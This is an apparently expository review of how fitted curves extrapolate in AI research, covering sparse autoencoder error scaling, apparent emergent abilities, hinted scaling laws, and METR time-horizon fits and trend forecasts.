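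Both cases give a power law without a floor, so we cannot tell from an error curve which one applies. Michaud and colleagues do not know either, because they have not measured the true feature frequencies or the manifolds' shapes. Their SAEs used thousands of entries on some artificial manifolds, but on others extra entries stopped helping almost immediately. The SAEs did not divide up manifolds whose points also varied in distance from the centre. If real features are like that, the loss of entries to common manifolds may not be a problem. But a feature whose reconstruction error levels off above zero adds a constant to the total error, so the same model could then produce a floor.

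The assumption about frequencies has some support. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked the dictionary entries of three SAEs by how often they were active. The frequencies roughly followed a power law with exponents from 1.00 to 1.20 in the middle of the ranking, then dropped more steeply among the rarest entries. In Michaud and colleagues' simplest case, these exponents correspond to α between 0 and 0.2, and a steeper tail would make the error fall faster than a power law at large widths. However, the frequencies of dictionary entries may differ from those of real features, because a real feature may be spread over many entries or missing from the dictionary.

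### What a larger dictionary could explain

If the power law without a floor is right, a wide enough dictionary could account for almost everything in a model's activations with only 32 entries active at a time. However, the line from the worked example reaches an error of 0.05 only at about 10 quadrillion (10^16) entries. If Gao and colleagues' law is right, about a fifth of the variation would remain unexplained at k = 32 however wide the dictionary, and researchers would have to allow more active entries or use another method to explain it. The problem may be worse for larger language models. Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed k, larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and that their errors fell more slowly with width.

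The evidence suggests that the missing fifth is relevant to what the model does. Engels and colleagues found that linear and nonlinear error both worsen a model's predictions in proportion to their size. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions of their 16-million-entry SAE, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on a more common scale, which compares the increase in loss with the increase from setting all the activations to zero. That score sounds much better mainly because zeroing the activations raises the loss so much.

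There is some dispute about whether SAE errors do unusual harm. As Engels and colleagues recount, Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that these errors raise a model's loss more than random changes of the same size. Later studies found that this difference disappears when the random changes point along the difference between two real activations.

A very low error would not prove that anyone understood the model. The infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 reconstructs perfectly, but its dictionary just lists every direction and contains no information about how the model works. The error of finite SAEs can also fall without revealing more about the model. Choosing 32 entries from 16,384 takes about 330 bits, while choosing 32 from 16.8 million takes about 650, so part of the improvement with width comes from a longer description. In Michaud and colleagues' simulation, the error keeps falling while 97% of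 the entries add no new feature.

Researchers therefore need to check the entries themselves. Gao and colleagues describe an entry that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Explaining it as a detector of the word "stop" would cover every case in which it was active, and would score well on a test that checks only those cases, but it would wrongly predict activity wherever else the word appears. Gao and colleagues found that wider SAEs generally did better on several tests of usefulness and interpretability, but judged that many of the entries, especially those for GPT-4, did not yet have a single clear meaning across randomly chosen activations.

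## Changes of metric and finer sampling: capabilities that seem to appear suddenly

On some tests, small language models score no better than chance while much larger ones do well. A flat line fits the small models' scores, and so does any curve that stays flat over the measured range and rises later. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and argued that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it.

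One example is a set of arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given a single worked example, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. But Google's PaLM, which has a similar architecture, improved greatly between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters. Extrapolating GPT-3's flat scores would have given a wrong forecast for a model trained with about ten times more compute.

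### How exact scoring delays the rise

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. Under exact-match accuracy, for instance, an answer scores a point only if every token is right. If an answer has 20 tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p²⁰.

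| Per-token accuracy p | Exact-match accuracy | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |

The last column falls in proportion to the per-token error, while exact-match accuracy stays near zero until p is high.

Schaeffer and colleagues assumed for illustration that the loss per token is a power law in model size x, b·x^(-c). Since per-token accuracy p is e^(-loss), exact-match accuracy on 20 tokens is exp(−20·b·x^(-c)). Suppose c is 0.5 and each model is eight times larger than the last, roughly the spacing of the PaLM models. Four successive models might then have per-token accuracies of 0.53, 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97, and exact-match scores of 0.0003%, 1%, 21% and 57%. The exact-match scores make it look like an ability appears between the second model and the third.

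The same formula limits how abrupt the rise can be. With x on a logarithmic axis, longer answers shift the curve to the right without making it steeper. The curve is always steepest at 37% accuracy, where its slope is 0.85·c per tenfold increase in scale, or 42 percentage points when c is 0.5. For accuracy to climb from 5% to 80% in one doubling of scale, the exponent c would have to be about 3.7. The loss per token would then fall thirteenfold in that doubling, so the smooth metric would change suddenly too. Exact scoring can therefore explain why accuracy rises late, but if the loss follows an ordinary power law, it cannot explain an arbitrarily sharp rise.

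Small test sets add to the impression of a jump. A model with p = 0.7 gets 0.08% of the 20-token answers right, so it has a 92% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. On average, it would get one question right in about 1,250, and a model with p = 0.6 would get one right in about 27,000. A score of zero on a short test is therefore weak evidence that the ability is absent.

### Testing the metric explanation

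Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, accuracy on the longer answers appeared to jump. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly. When they kept exact match but generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as p^L predicts.

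This is good evidence that exact-match scoring and short tests created the apparent jump in these two tasks. It is weaker evidence that nothing sudden happens between the measured sizes, because only four models were available (350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters), and the largest is 26 times the size of the next.

They also examined published results from BIG-Bench. In a hand-labelled list, emergent abilities appeared under only four of 39 metrics, and two of those, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results used those two metrics. They ran a more direct test on tasks where LaMDA's scores had jumped under multiple-choice grade, which gives a point only if the right option has the highest probability. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score,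 which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities.

Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. This shows that a metric can produce a jump, but not that it produced any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported abilities look like products of the analysis and that others may be real.

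### Jumps that remain under smoother metrics

Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, answered the criticism in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argued that for many tasks, users want an exact match. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and partial credit for 37 is of little use to them. This is a fair point about which quantity to forecast, but it doesn't conflict with Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation of why that quantity rises late. A smooth metric is useful for forecasting if it can predict exact match, and Wei had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

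The 2022 paper had already tried this on six BIG-Bench tasks. The loss on the correct answers improved even among models whose scores were near chance, which supports the metric explanation. But Wei and colleagues could not use the loss to predict the scale at which the scores would rise. On one of the tasks, transcribing the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss had a large kink. Wei also gives an example in which several metrics that give partial credit all rise sharply at the same scale.

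In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 datasets after about every 43 billion tokens of training and plotted the scores against training loss. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size.

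On eight datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU and C-Eval, two collections of multiple-choice exam questions, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues also plotted a continuous measure, the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and it too began to improve only at about 2.2. They did not repeat this check for GSM8K, so exact scoring of long solutions could still explain the delay there.

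The Brier score improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues warn that a better Brier score doesn't necessarily mean better answers. With four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75 (lower is better), even though neither prediction contains any information about the correct answer. Part of the smooth improvement in LaMDA's Brier scores could come from models becoming less overconfident.

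Du and colleagues found that exam scores rose gradually after the threshold rather than jumping. Forecasters still can't predict where such a rise will start from the scores before it, because those scores are flat and contain no sign of the threshold.

Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) uses an analogy to explain why smooth improvement in an underlying skill may not help predict a sudden gain in performance. An athlete's jump height grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises suddenly. Anyone who measures jump height can predict that rise. But for many reasoning tasks, nobody knows beforehand which simpler skills they combine, so there is no equivalent of height to measure.

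### Variation between training runs

A jump can also come from chance differences between training runs. Each run starts from random numbers set by a seed, so two runs of the same size can end up with different abilities. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that scores across seeds can form two separate groups, and lists this among the discontinuities that remain even with smoother metrics.

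Suppose that runs that learn a task score 90%, runs that fail score 5%, and the share of runs that learn it rises from 10% to 50% to 90% over three model sizes. The average score rises fairly smoothly, from 13.5% to 47.5% to 81.5%. But a laboratory that trains one model of each size sees only scores of 5% or 90%, and the jump could come at any of the three sizes. More seeds would make the average predictable but not the score of a single large run, for which the useful forecast is a probability of success.

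### Four-digit addition: no trace before the break

Averaging over seeds also doesn't remove every sharp change. Caballero and colleagues trained small networks on 144 to 1,008 examples of four-digit addition, averaging more than 1,000 seeds at each dataset size. The curve still had a sharp break near 415 examples. Their broken power law predicted the rest of the curve only when the fitted data extended to at least 720 examples, 1.7 times the number at the break.

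They then removed the noise by generating points from the fitted formula. Even with these perfect data, the fit had to include points up to about 415 examples. Noise therefore explains why they needed to go from 415 to 720, but they would have had to reach the break even without it.

This is because a sharp break hardly affects the broken power law until the scale is close to the break. An illustrative example is an error curve that is flat before a break at 415 and has an exponent of 5 after it, with a sharpness f of 0.02.

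| Training examples | Reduction in error caused by the break |
|---|---|
| 332 | 0.00014% |
| 374 | 0.05% |
| 415 | 7% |
| 457 | 38% |
| 498 | 60% |

If individual runs vary by 10%, averaging about 38,000 of them at 374 examples would give a standard error as small as the effect. At 332 examples, it would take about five billion runs. At half the number of examples where the break occurs, the effect is less than one part in 10¹⁶, smaller than the rounding error in ordinary computer arithmetic. In a smooth formula, the break mathematically affects the whole curve, but here no experiment or standard fitting program could use that effect.

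Finer sampling therefore helps with some jumps and not others. In the 20-token example, the small models already have a little of the ability, and a longer test can detect it. When there is a sharp break, models below it may have none of the ability, and the remaining option is to measure something else that changes earlier.

### Predicting scores from small models

Researchers have tried several such measurements, most commonly loss. They fit one curve from compute to loss and another from loss to the test score. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) lists this two-stage method among the responses to irregular scores. Loss is a better scale variable than model size for this purpose because the size at which an ability appears depends on the training data and method. For example, on 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance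 while GPT-3 with 175 billion did not.

Fitting the second curve still requires models that score above chance. Du and colleagues trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and all of them stayed close to chance on the four difficult datasets. Nobody could have located the threshold of 2.2 from those models, even with accurate predictions of the loss.

Snell and colleagues (2024) changed the models instead of the metric. They fine-tuned small models on varying amounts of task data and fitted a law relating performance to that amount, according to *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026). Fine-tuning can raise a small model's score above chance, and the fitted law then gives a prediction for models that have not been fine-tuned. This works only if the law can relate the effect of more task data to the effect of greater scale.

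Ruan and colleagues (2024) avoided training a new series of models by using many existing ones from different developers. They inferred a few underlying variables from the models' scores and used these in place of scale. But developers change their methods over time. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* notes that training on the target tasks can make scores look more predictable while mixing in effects of the release date.

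Krajewski and colleagues (2025) predicted accuracy directly from compute and found that simple power laws often work when the training set-up is controlled. However, they fitted these laws only to models that already scored above chance, as van Adrichem and colleagues point out. The approach can predict how an ability improves once it is measurable, but not when it will become measurable.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project that had related test scores to loss, to see how often such predictions are possible. Only 18, or 39%, closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 into five groups: scores that got worse with scale, changed direction, were very noisy, had no trend, or rose suddenly along something like a sigmoid.

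The 39% describes one set of models and tests, and the classification depends on both. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in one project but improved regularly in another, which used different models and a different number of answer options. Performance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second project because the models there covered too narrow a range of losses. Measuring loss on computer code instead of web text also reversed which of two training datasets looked better on one question-answering test.

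Some researchers have responded by no longer assuming a particular functional form. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) takes this approach, citing the diversity of scaling behaviours as a major obstacle to extrapolation.

### Giving small models a hint

The most direct recent attempt to predict scores that start near zero is by van Adrichem and colleagues. They make each question easier by controlled amounts, so that small models score above zero, and fit a single formula for how the score depends on both scale and the amount of help. In one version, called truncation, the model gets the first part of a worked solution. In another, called masking, it gets the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third, a stronger model that has been given the solution influences the choice of each token.

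If C is the logarithm of compute and H is the amount of help, the fitted score is

max(F, L + (A − L)·σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(-z)).

The score stays at F until the sigmoid rises above F, and A is the ceiling. The formula assumes that help and compute can replace each other at a constant rate.

In a simplified example with F = L = 0 and A = 1, a model trained with 10²⁰ operations scores 12% (z = −2) with H = 0.4 and 27% (z = −1) with H = 0.5. A model with ten times more compute scores 73% (z = +1) with H = 0.5. Raising H by 0.1 therefore adds 1 to z, and ten times more compute adds 2. Without help (H = 0), the smaller model scores 0.25% (z = −6), which a short test could easily record as zero. A model with 1,000 times more compute would score 50% (z = 0), also without help.

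Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the method on Delphi, using models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations. The largest scored 25.9% on GSM8K. When fitted only to models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, the version with a stronger model predicted this score to within 3 percentage points, while a sigmoid fitted to the ordinary scores was 13 points too low. Including models trained with up to 10²² operations reduced the ordinary sigmoid's error only to 12 points.

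The ordinary sigmoid can also predict too high a score. Fitted to just two small models from the Qwen2.5 family, it predicted close to 100% on AIME for a model that scored 12%. Two scores near zero leave the position and steepness of the rise almost unconstrained. The average of the truncation and masking forecasts was off by 3 points. Across all the model families and tests in the main comparison, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

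These are strong results for predicting an exact-match score, which Wei had asked for, but there are reasons for caution. On Delphi, forecasts were much too low with masking alone and much too high with truncation alone, and their average did well because these errors cancelled. The researchers also chose the formula after seeing how it described all the models, including the largest. Finally, the method needs several runs at each scale. With only the original seed at each compute budget, the best version's mean error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

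The most important assumption is that help and compute trade off at a constant rate. A partial solution may reveal the idea that a small model could never find by itself. If the ability to find that idea appears suddenly at larger scale, scores with hints could rise smoothly and still lead to a wrong prediction of when models will succeed without hints.

The same team also found that a smooth metric can rank models about as poorly as chance. They took seven models that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, and ranked them by their loss on the reference solutions. The agreement with the true ranking was −0.05, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On AIME it was 0.33. The team deliberately chose models close in ability, so loss may still separate models that are further apart.

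### When a falling trend turns upward

All of these methods are harder to apply when a score changes direction. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. GPT-3 models repeated them more often as they got larger, so extrapolating would have predicted even less truthful models at larger scales. But on a multiple-choice version, the 280-billion-parameter Gopher scored more than 20 percentage points above chance, while smaller Gopher models did no better than chance. One plausible explanation is that models learn popular misconceptions before they learn that these are wrong.

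This reversal spans two model families and two versions of the test, and the test's questions were chosen to be difficult for GPT-3. Wei points to cleaner cases, known as U-shaped scaling, in which performance falls over several model sizes and then suddenly rises. Similarly, Wei and colleagues report that instruction tuning, which trains a model on tasks phrased as instructions, made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks but improved a model with 68 billion. Other researchers soon got the benefit from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, so the crossover doesn't always happen at the same size.

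The broken power law can represent a falling trend that turns upward, but a sharp turn is as hard to predict as the break in four-digit addition. Some tasks that Lourie and colleagues classed as getting worse with scale may therefore improve in models larger than those tested.

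## Success rate against task length: reading high reliability off a fitted curve

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, fits an AI's success rate against task length, measured in human working time. In most of the earlier cases, the scale variable described an AI system or its training. The fitted curve gives the AI's time horizon, which is the length of tasks that it completes with a stated probability. The best-known horizons are for 50%, but someone who wants to delegate work may need 99%, and the 99% horizon depends heavily on the functional form.

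### How METR measures a time horizon

The suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The task's human time is the geometric mean of their successful times. For 29% of tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, there is no usable measurement, and an expert's value replaces it.
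2. The AI attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
4. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p, which is h·(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

The 80% horizon is therefore h·(1/4)^(1/β), and the 99% horizon is h·(1/99)^(1/β). METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of about 0.6 per doubling of task length, which corresponds to β = 0.87 in this formula. At that slope, each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8. The 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a two-hundredth of the 50% horizon.

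A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks whose length equals its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### A dozen curves for one AI

In a March 2026 note, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR tried eleven alternatives to its standard curve. These are the main kinds.

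| Alternative | Difference from the standard logistic |
|---|---|
| Fixed slope | All AIs share one β |
| Reliability ceiling | Success can never exceed 99.5% |
| Cauchy | Success approaches 100% much more slowly as tasks get shorter |
| Weibull | Failure is an event that can happen at any point in a task |
| Least squares | Failures on tasks that looked almost certain count for much less |
| Local regression, splines, rolling averages | No fixed formula |

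Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had the longest horizon at the time. Its estimated horizon varied between curves by a factor of about 1.5 at a 50% success rate and about 2 at 80%. The standard curve gave about 12 hours at 50% and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%. Most of the alternatives gave a shorter horizon at 50%, and many gave a longer one at 80%.

The cause is a small number of failures on very easy tasks. As tasks get shorter, the logistic curve soon predicts almost certain success. The fit maximises likelihood, so it penalises a failure ten times as heavily where the curve gives a 99.9% chance of success as where it gives 50% (ln 1,000 is 6.9 and ln 2 is 0.69). A shallower curve reduces that penalty, but it also lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR checked this by changing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. Although the altered results were strictly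 better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

METR compared the curves using leave-one-out scores, removing a whole family of similar tasks each time. The fixed-slope logistic had the lowest error on both measures, but local regression, the Weibull curve and most of the other logistic versions did similarly well, so the test did not single out one shape. The results also suggest that there is too little data to estimate a separate slope for each AI. With a shared slope, every AI's 99% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so it gives no evidence about that AI's reliability beyond what the 50% horizon provides.

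The choice of tasks affects the 50% horizon more than the choice of curve does. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. In version 1.1 of the suite, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people 8 hours or more from 14 to only 31, and none takes more than 30 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of research-engineering tasks. METR now calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

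Errors in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low. METR estimates that correcting for random errors would lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%, though it is very unsure of this. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for failed human attempts, which raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

### Equal multiples are not equal steps

The logistic curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. In the simpler of their two models, the logarithm of the odds of success is α − β·f(log₂ t), where α is the AI's ability and f converts human time t into difficulty for AIs. f can be any smooth function that never decreases, and it is the same for all 26 AIs.

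The fitted f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Where f is flat, a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Both new models predicted held-out task families better than the fixed-slope logistic on all twelve scores. For most AIs, the difference was too small to distinguish from noise. The gains were largest for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, while the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest AIs. These results are good evidence against treating equal multiples as equal progress, but give little reason to revise the 50% horizons of recent AIs.

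### Failure as a risk that builds up

A different functional form comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Its success rate is then p(t) = 2^(−t/h), where t is the task length and h is the 50% horizon, so doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The horizon at success rate p is h·ln(p)/ln(0.5), which makes the 80% horizon 0.32 of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it.

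This form has one constant where METR's has two. Ord drew its curves over METR's published charts and judged that it fitted about as well, but he did not run a formal test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's horizons were 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the 0.32 this form predicts, given the noise.

Gus Hamilton then fitted a Weibull curve, p(t) = exp(−(λt)^k), to the same kind of data. When k is 1, this is Ord's constant failure rate. When k is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord found this persuasive and gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. With k = 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon.

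The logistic fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon was only a twentieth of the logistic's. He leans slightly towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible a priori, and he concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. Part of the gap comes from a difference in the fitted slopes. If a Weibull with k = 0.6 and a logistic agree at both 50% and 80%, their 99% horizons differ by a factor of only 2.2. A twentyfold gap therefore requires the two fits to disagree at 50% or 80% too.

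### Three curves with the same 50% and 80% horizons

Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.9 hours. A constant failure rate matches both figures, since 12 × 0.322 = 3.86. The logistic with β = 1.22 also matches them, as does the Cauchy curve, p(t) = 1/2 + arctan(b·ln(h/t))/π, with b = 1.21. Between 3.9 and 12 hours, the three success rates differ by at most 3 percentage points. The table gives the predicted failure rates.

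| Human time | Logistic | Constant failure rate | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.03% | 0.10% | 4.0% |
| 15 minutes | 0.9% | 1.4% | 6.7% |
| 1 hour | 4.6% | 5.6% | 10% |
| 3.9 hours | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 84% | 94% | 83% |
| **99% horizon** | **17 minutes** | **10 minutes** | **0.2 microseconds** |

For the logistic, the 99% horizon is 720 minutes × (1/99)^(1/1.22), or about 17 minutes. For the constant failure rate, it is 720 × 0.0145, or about 10 minutes. The Cauchy curve reaches 99% only for tasks 240 billion times shorter than 12 hours, so in practice no task is short enough. Similarly, if a reliability ceiling keeps success from exceeding 99.5%, there is no 99.9% horizon.

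The gap between 10 and 17 minutes matters less than it looks, because Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes across a range that includes both lengths. An AI that succeeds on 99% of 10-minute tasks would probably do almost as well on 17-minute ones.

The slope makes a much bigger difference. METR's standard fit for Opus 4.6 has the same 50% horizon as this example but an 80% horizon of only 1 hour 10 minutes. Extending that logistic curve gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds instead of 17 minutes. If a few odd failures on easy tasks have made the curve too shallow, 20 seconds is too pessimistic. But those failures are the most direct evidence about reliability on easy tasks, so ignoring them would be a mistake.

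Researchers also disagree about which tasks an 80% success rate should refer to. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) separated success on a task of average difficulty for its length from success on a randomly chosen task of that length. The second rate is lower for short tasks, because unusually hard tasks lower the average more than unusually easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 21 minutes by the first definition and 0.8 minutes by the second.

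Someone delegating a variety of work needs the second definition. Researchers from METR replied that their simple logistic is already closer to that definition, because they fit it to both easy and hard tasks. A statistician working with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons for recent AIs about twice as long as METR's. He suggested that Moss's horizons were so short partly because Moss's model treats errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

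### Testing the easy end directly

METR does not publish 99% horizons. It says that measuring them would take many more tasks, that these would have to be very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. In the worked example, the Cauchy curve predicts 4 failures in 100 on one-minute tasks, and the logistic predicts about 1 in 3,000. A test of 100 independent one-minute tasks could distinguish the two, because the chance of succeeding on all 100 would be only 2% if the Cauchy curve were right. Distinguishing the logistic from a constant failure rate would take more than 1,000 independent attempts at 15-minute tasks.

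Very long tasks could separate those two curves with far fewer attempts. A few dozen 48-hour tasks would probably be enough, if they existed. But they would do little to rule out the Cauchy curve, which predicts almost the same failure rate as the logistic at that length.

Repeating the same few tasks is not enough either, because attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts were independent given the baseline's success rates, about 60% of the sets of attempts at a task would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. With a correlation of 0.5 between attempts, we would learn less about the overall success rate from eight attempts at one task than from one attempt at each of two tasks. Repeats do help to show whether a failure was bad luck or the AI cannot do that task at all.

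The best test of 99% reliability is therefore several attempts at each of many hundreds of different short tasks, with a person checking every failure. If one task in 200 is broken, the broken tasks alone account for half of the failures that a 99% success rate allows. The tasks should also come from the kind of work that people want to delegate, because horizons can be very different in other domains. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

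## Trends over time: exponential, faster-than-exponential and levelling forecasts of AI time horizons

The 50% time horizons of successive AIs rise steeply when plotted against release date. Forecasters have interpreted this rise as exponential, as faster than exponential, and as the first half of a curve that is about to level off. When the horizontal axis is the amount of training, researchers can get a point further along it by training a model for longer. Here the axis is the date, so they have to wait.

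### Seven months per doubling

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon and fitted a straight line to its logarithm:

log h = β₀ + β₁·d

Here h is an AI's 50% horizon and d is its release date. The horizon grows exponentially, with a doubling time of log 2 divided by β₁. For the leading models since GPT-2 in 2019, the doubling time was about seven months. Kwa and colleagues predicted that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes at the time, and a working month of 167 hours is 170 times as long. Reaching a one-month horizon would take 7.4 doublings, or 52 months at the seven-month pace.

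*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time of AI time horizons at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* described growth as tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, up from 3.3-fold a year. The post predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending.

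METR was more cautious. It found that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks, and it did not re-estimate the pre-2023 models on the new suite, so the old and new growth rates can't be compared over the whole period. People who agree that growth is exponential therefore still have at least two growth rates to choose from.

### A sigmoid with its inflection in the past

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that the data support levelling off about as well as continued growth. They took the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and fitted

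h = γ·σ(δ₁·d + δ₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(-z)) and γ is the ceiling.

The estimated inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper. Kwa and colleagues had also tried a sigmoid, but reported an inflection point far in the future.

A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the ceiling can be estimated from the horizon on that date. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. A curve that runs between them is at about 1 hour 40 minutes at the inflection point in early June, so its ceiling is roughly 3 hours 20 minutes.

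Ge and colleagues compared this curve with METR's exponential and with three versions of a two-part model of their own.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss | Constants in the trend | What the fit optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes | 3 | Squared error in h |
| Two-part model with sigmoids | 204 | 14 minutes | 6 | Likelihood of the task results |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes | 2 | Squared error in log h |
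| Two-part model with splines | 512 | 23 minutes | 14 | Likelihood of the task results |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes | 6 | Likelihood of the task results |

The typical miss is the square root of the error. It must be in minutes, because a miss of five hours would be longer than any horizon in the data.

### Minutes or logarithms

Only the single sigmoid was fitted to minimise the quantity in the table's second column, so its first place is weak evidence in its favour. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that every score comes from the same data as the fit.

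The choice of error measure also explains where the inflection point comes from. If a curve puts a 137-minute horizon 10% too high, the squared error is 188 in minutes and 0.009 in natural logarithms. If it gives 10 minutes for a model whose real horizon is 1 minute, a much worse miss, the squared error is only 81 in minutes but 5.3 in logarithms. A fit in raw minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the few newest models, and can be wrong about the early ones by large factors with little effect on the total error. The newest models happened to lie close to a straight line over a single year, and a sigmoid is nearly straight around its inflection point.

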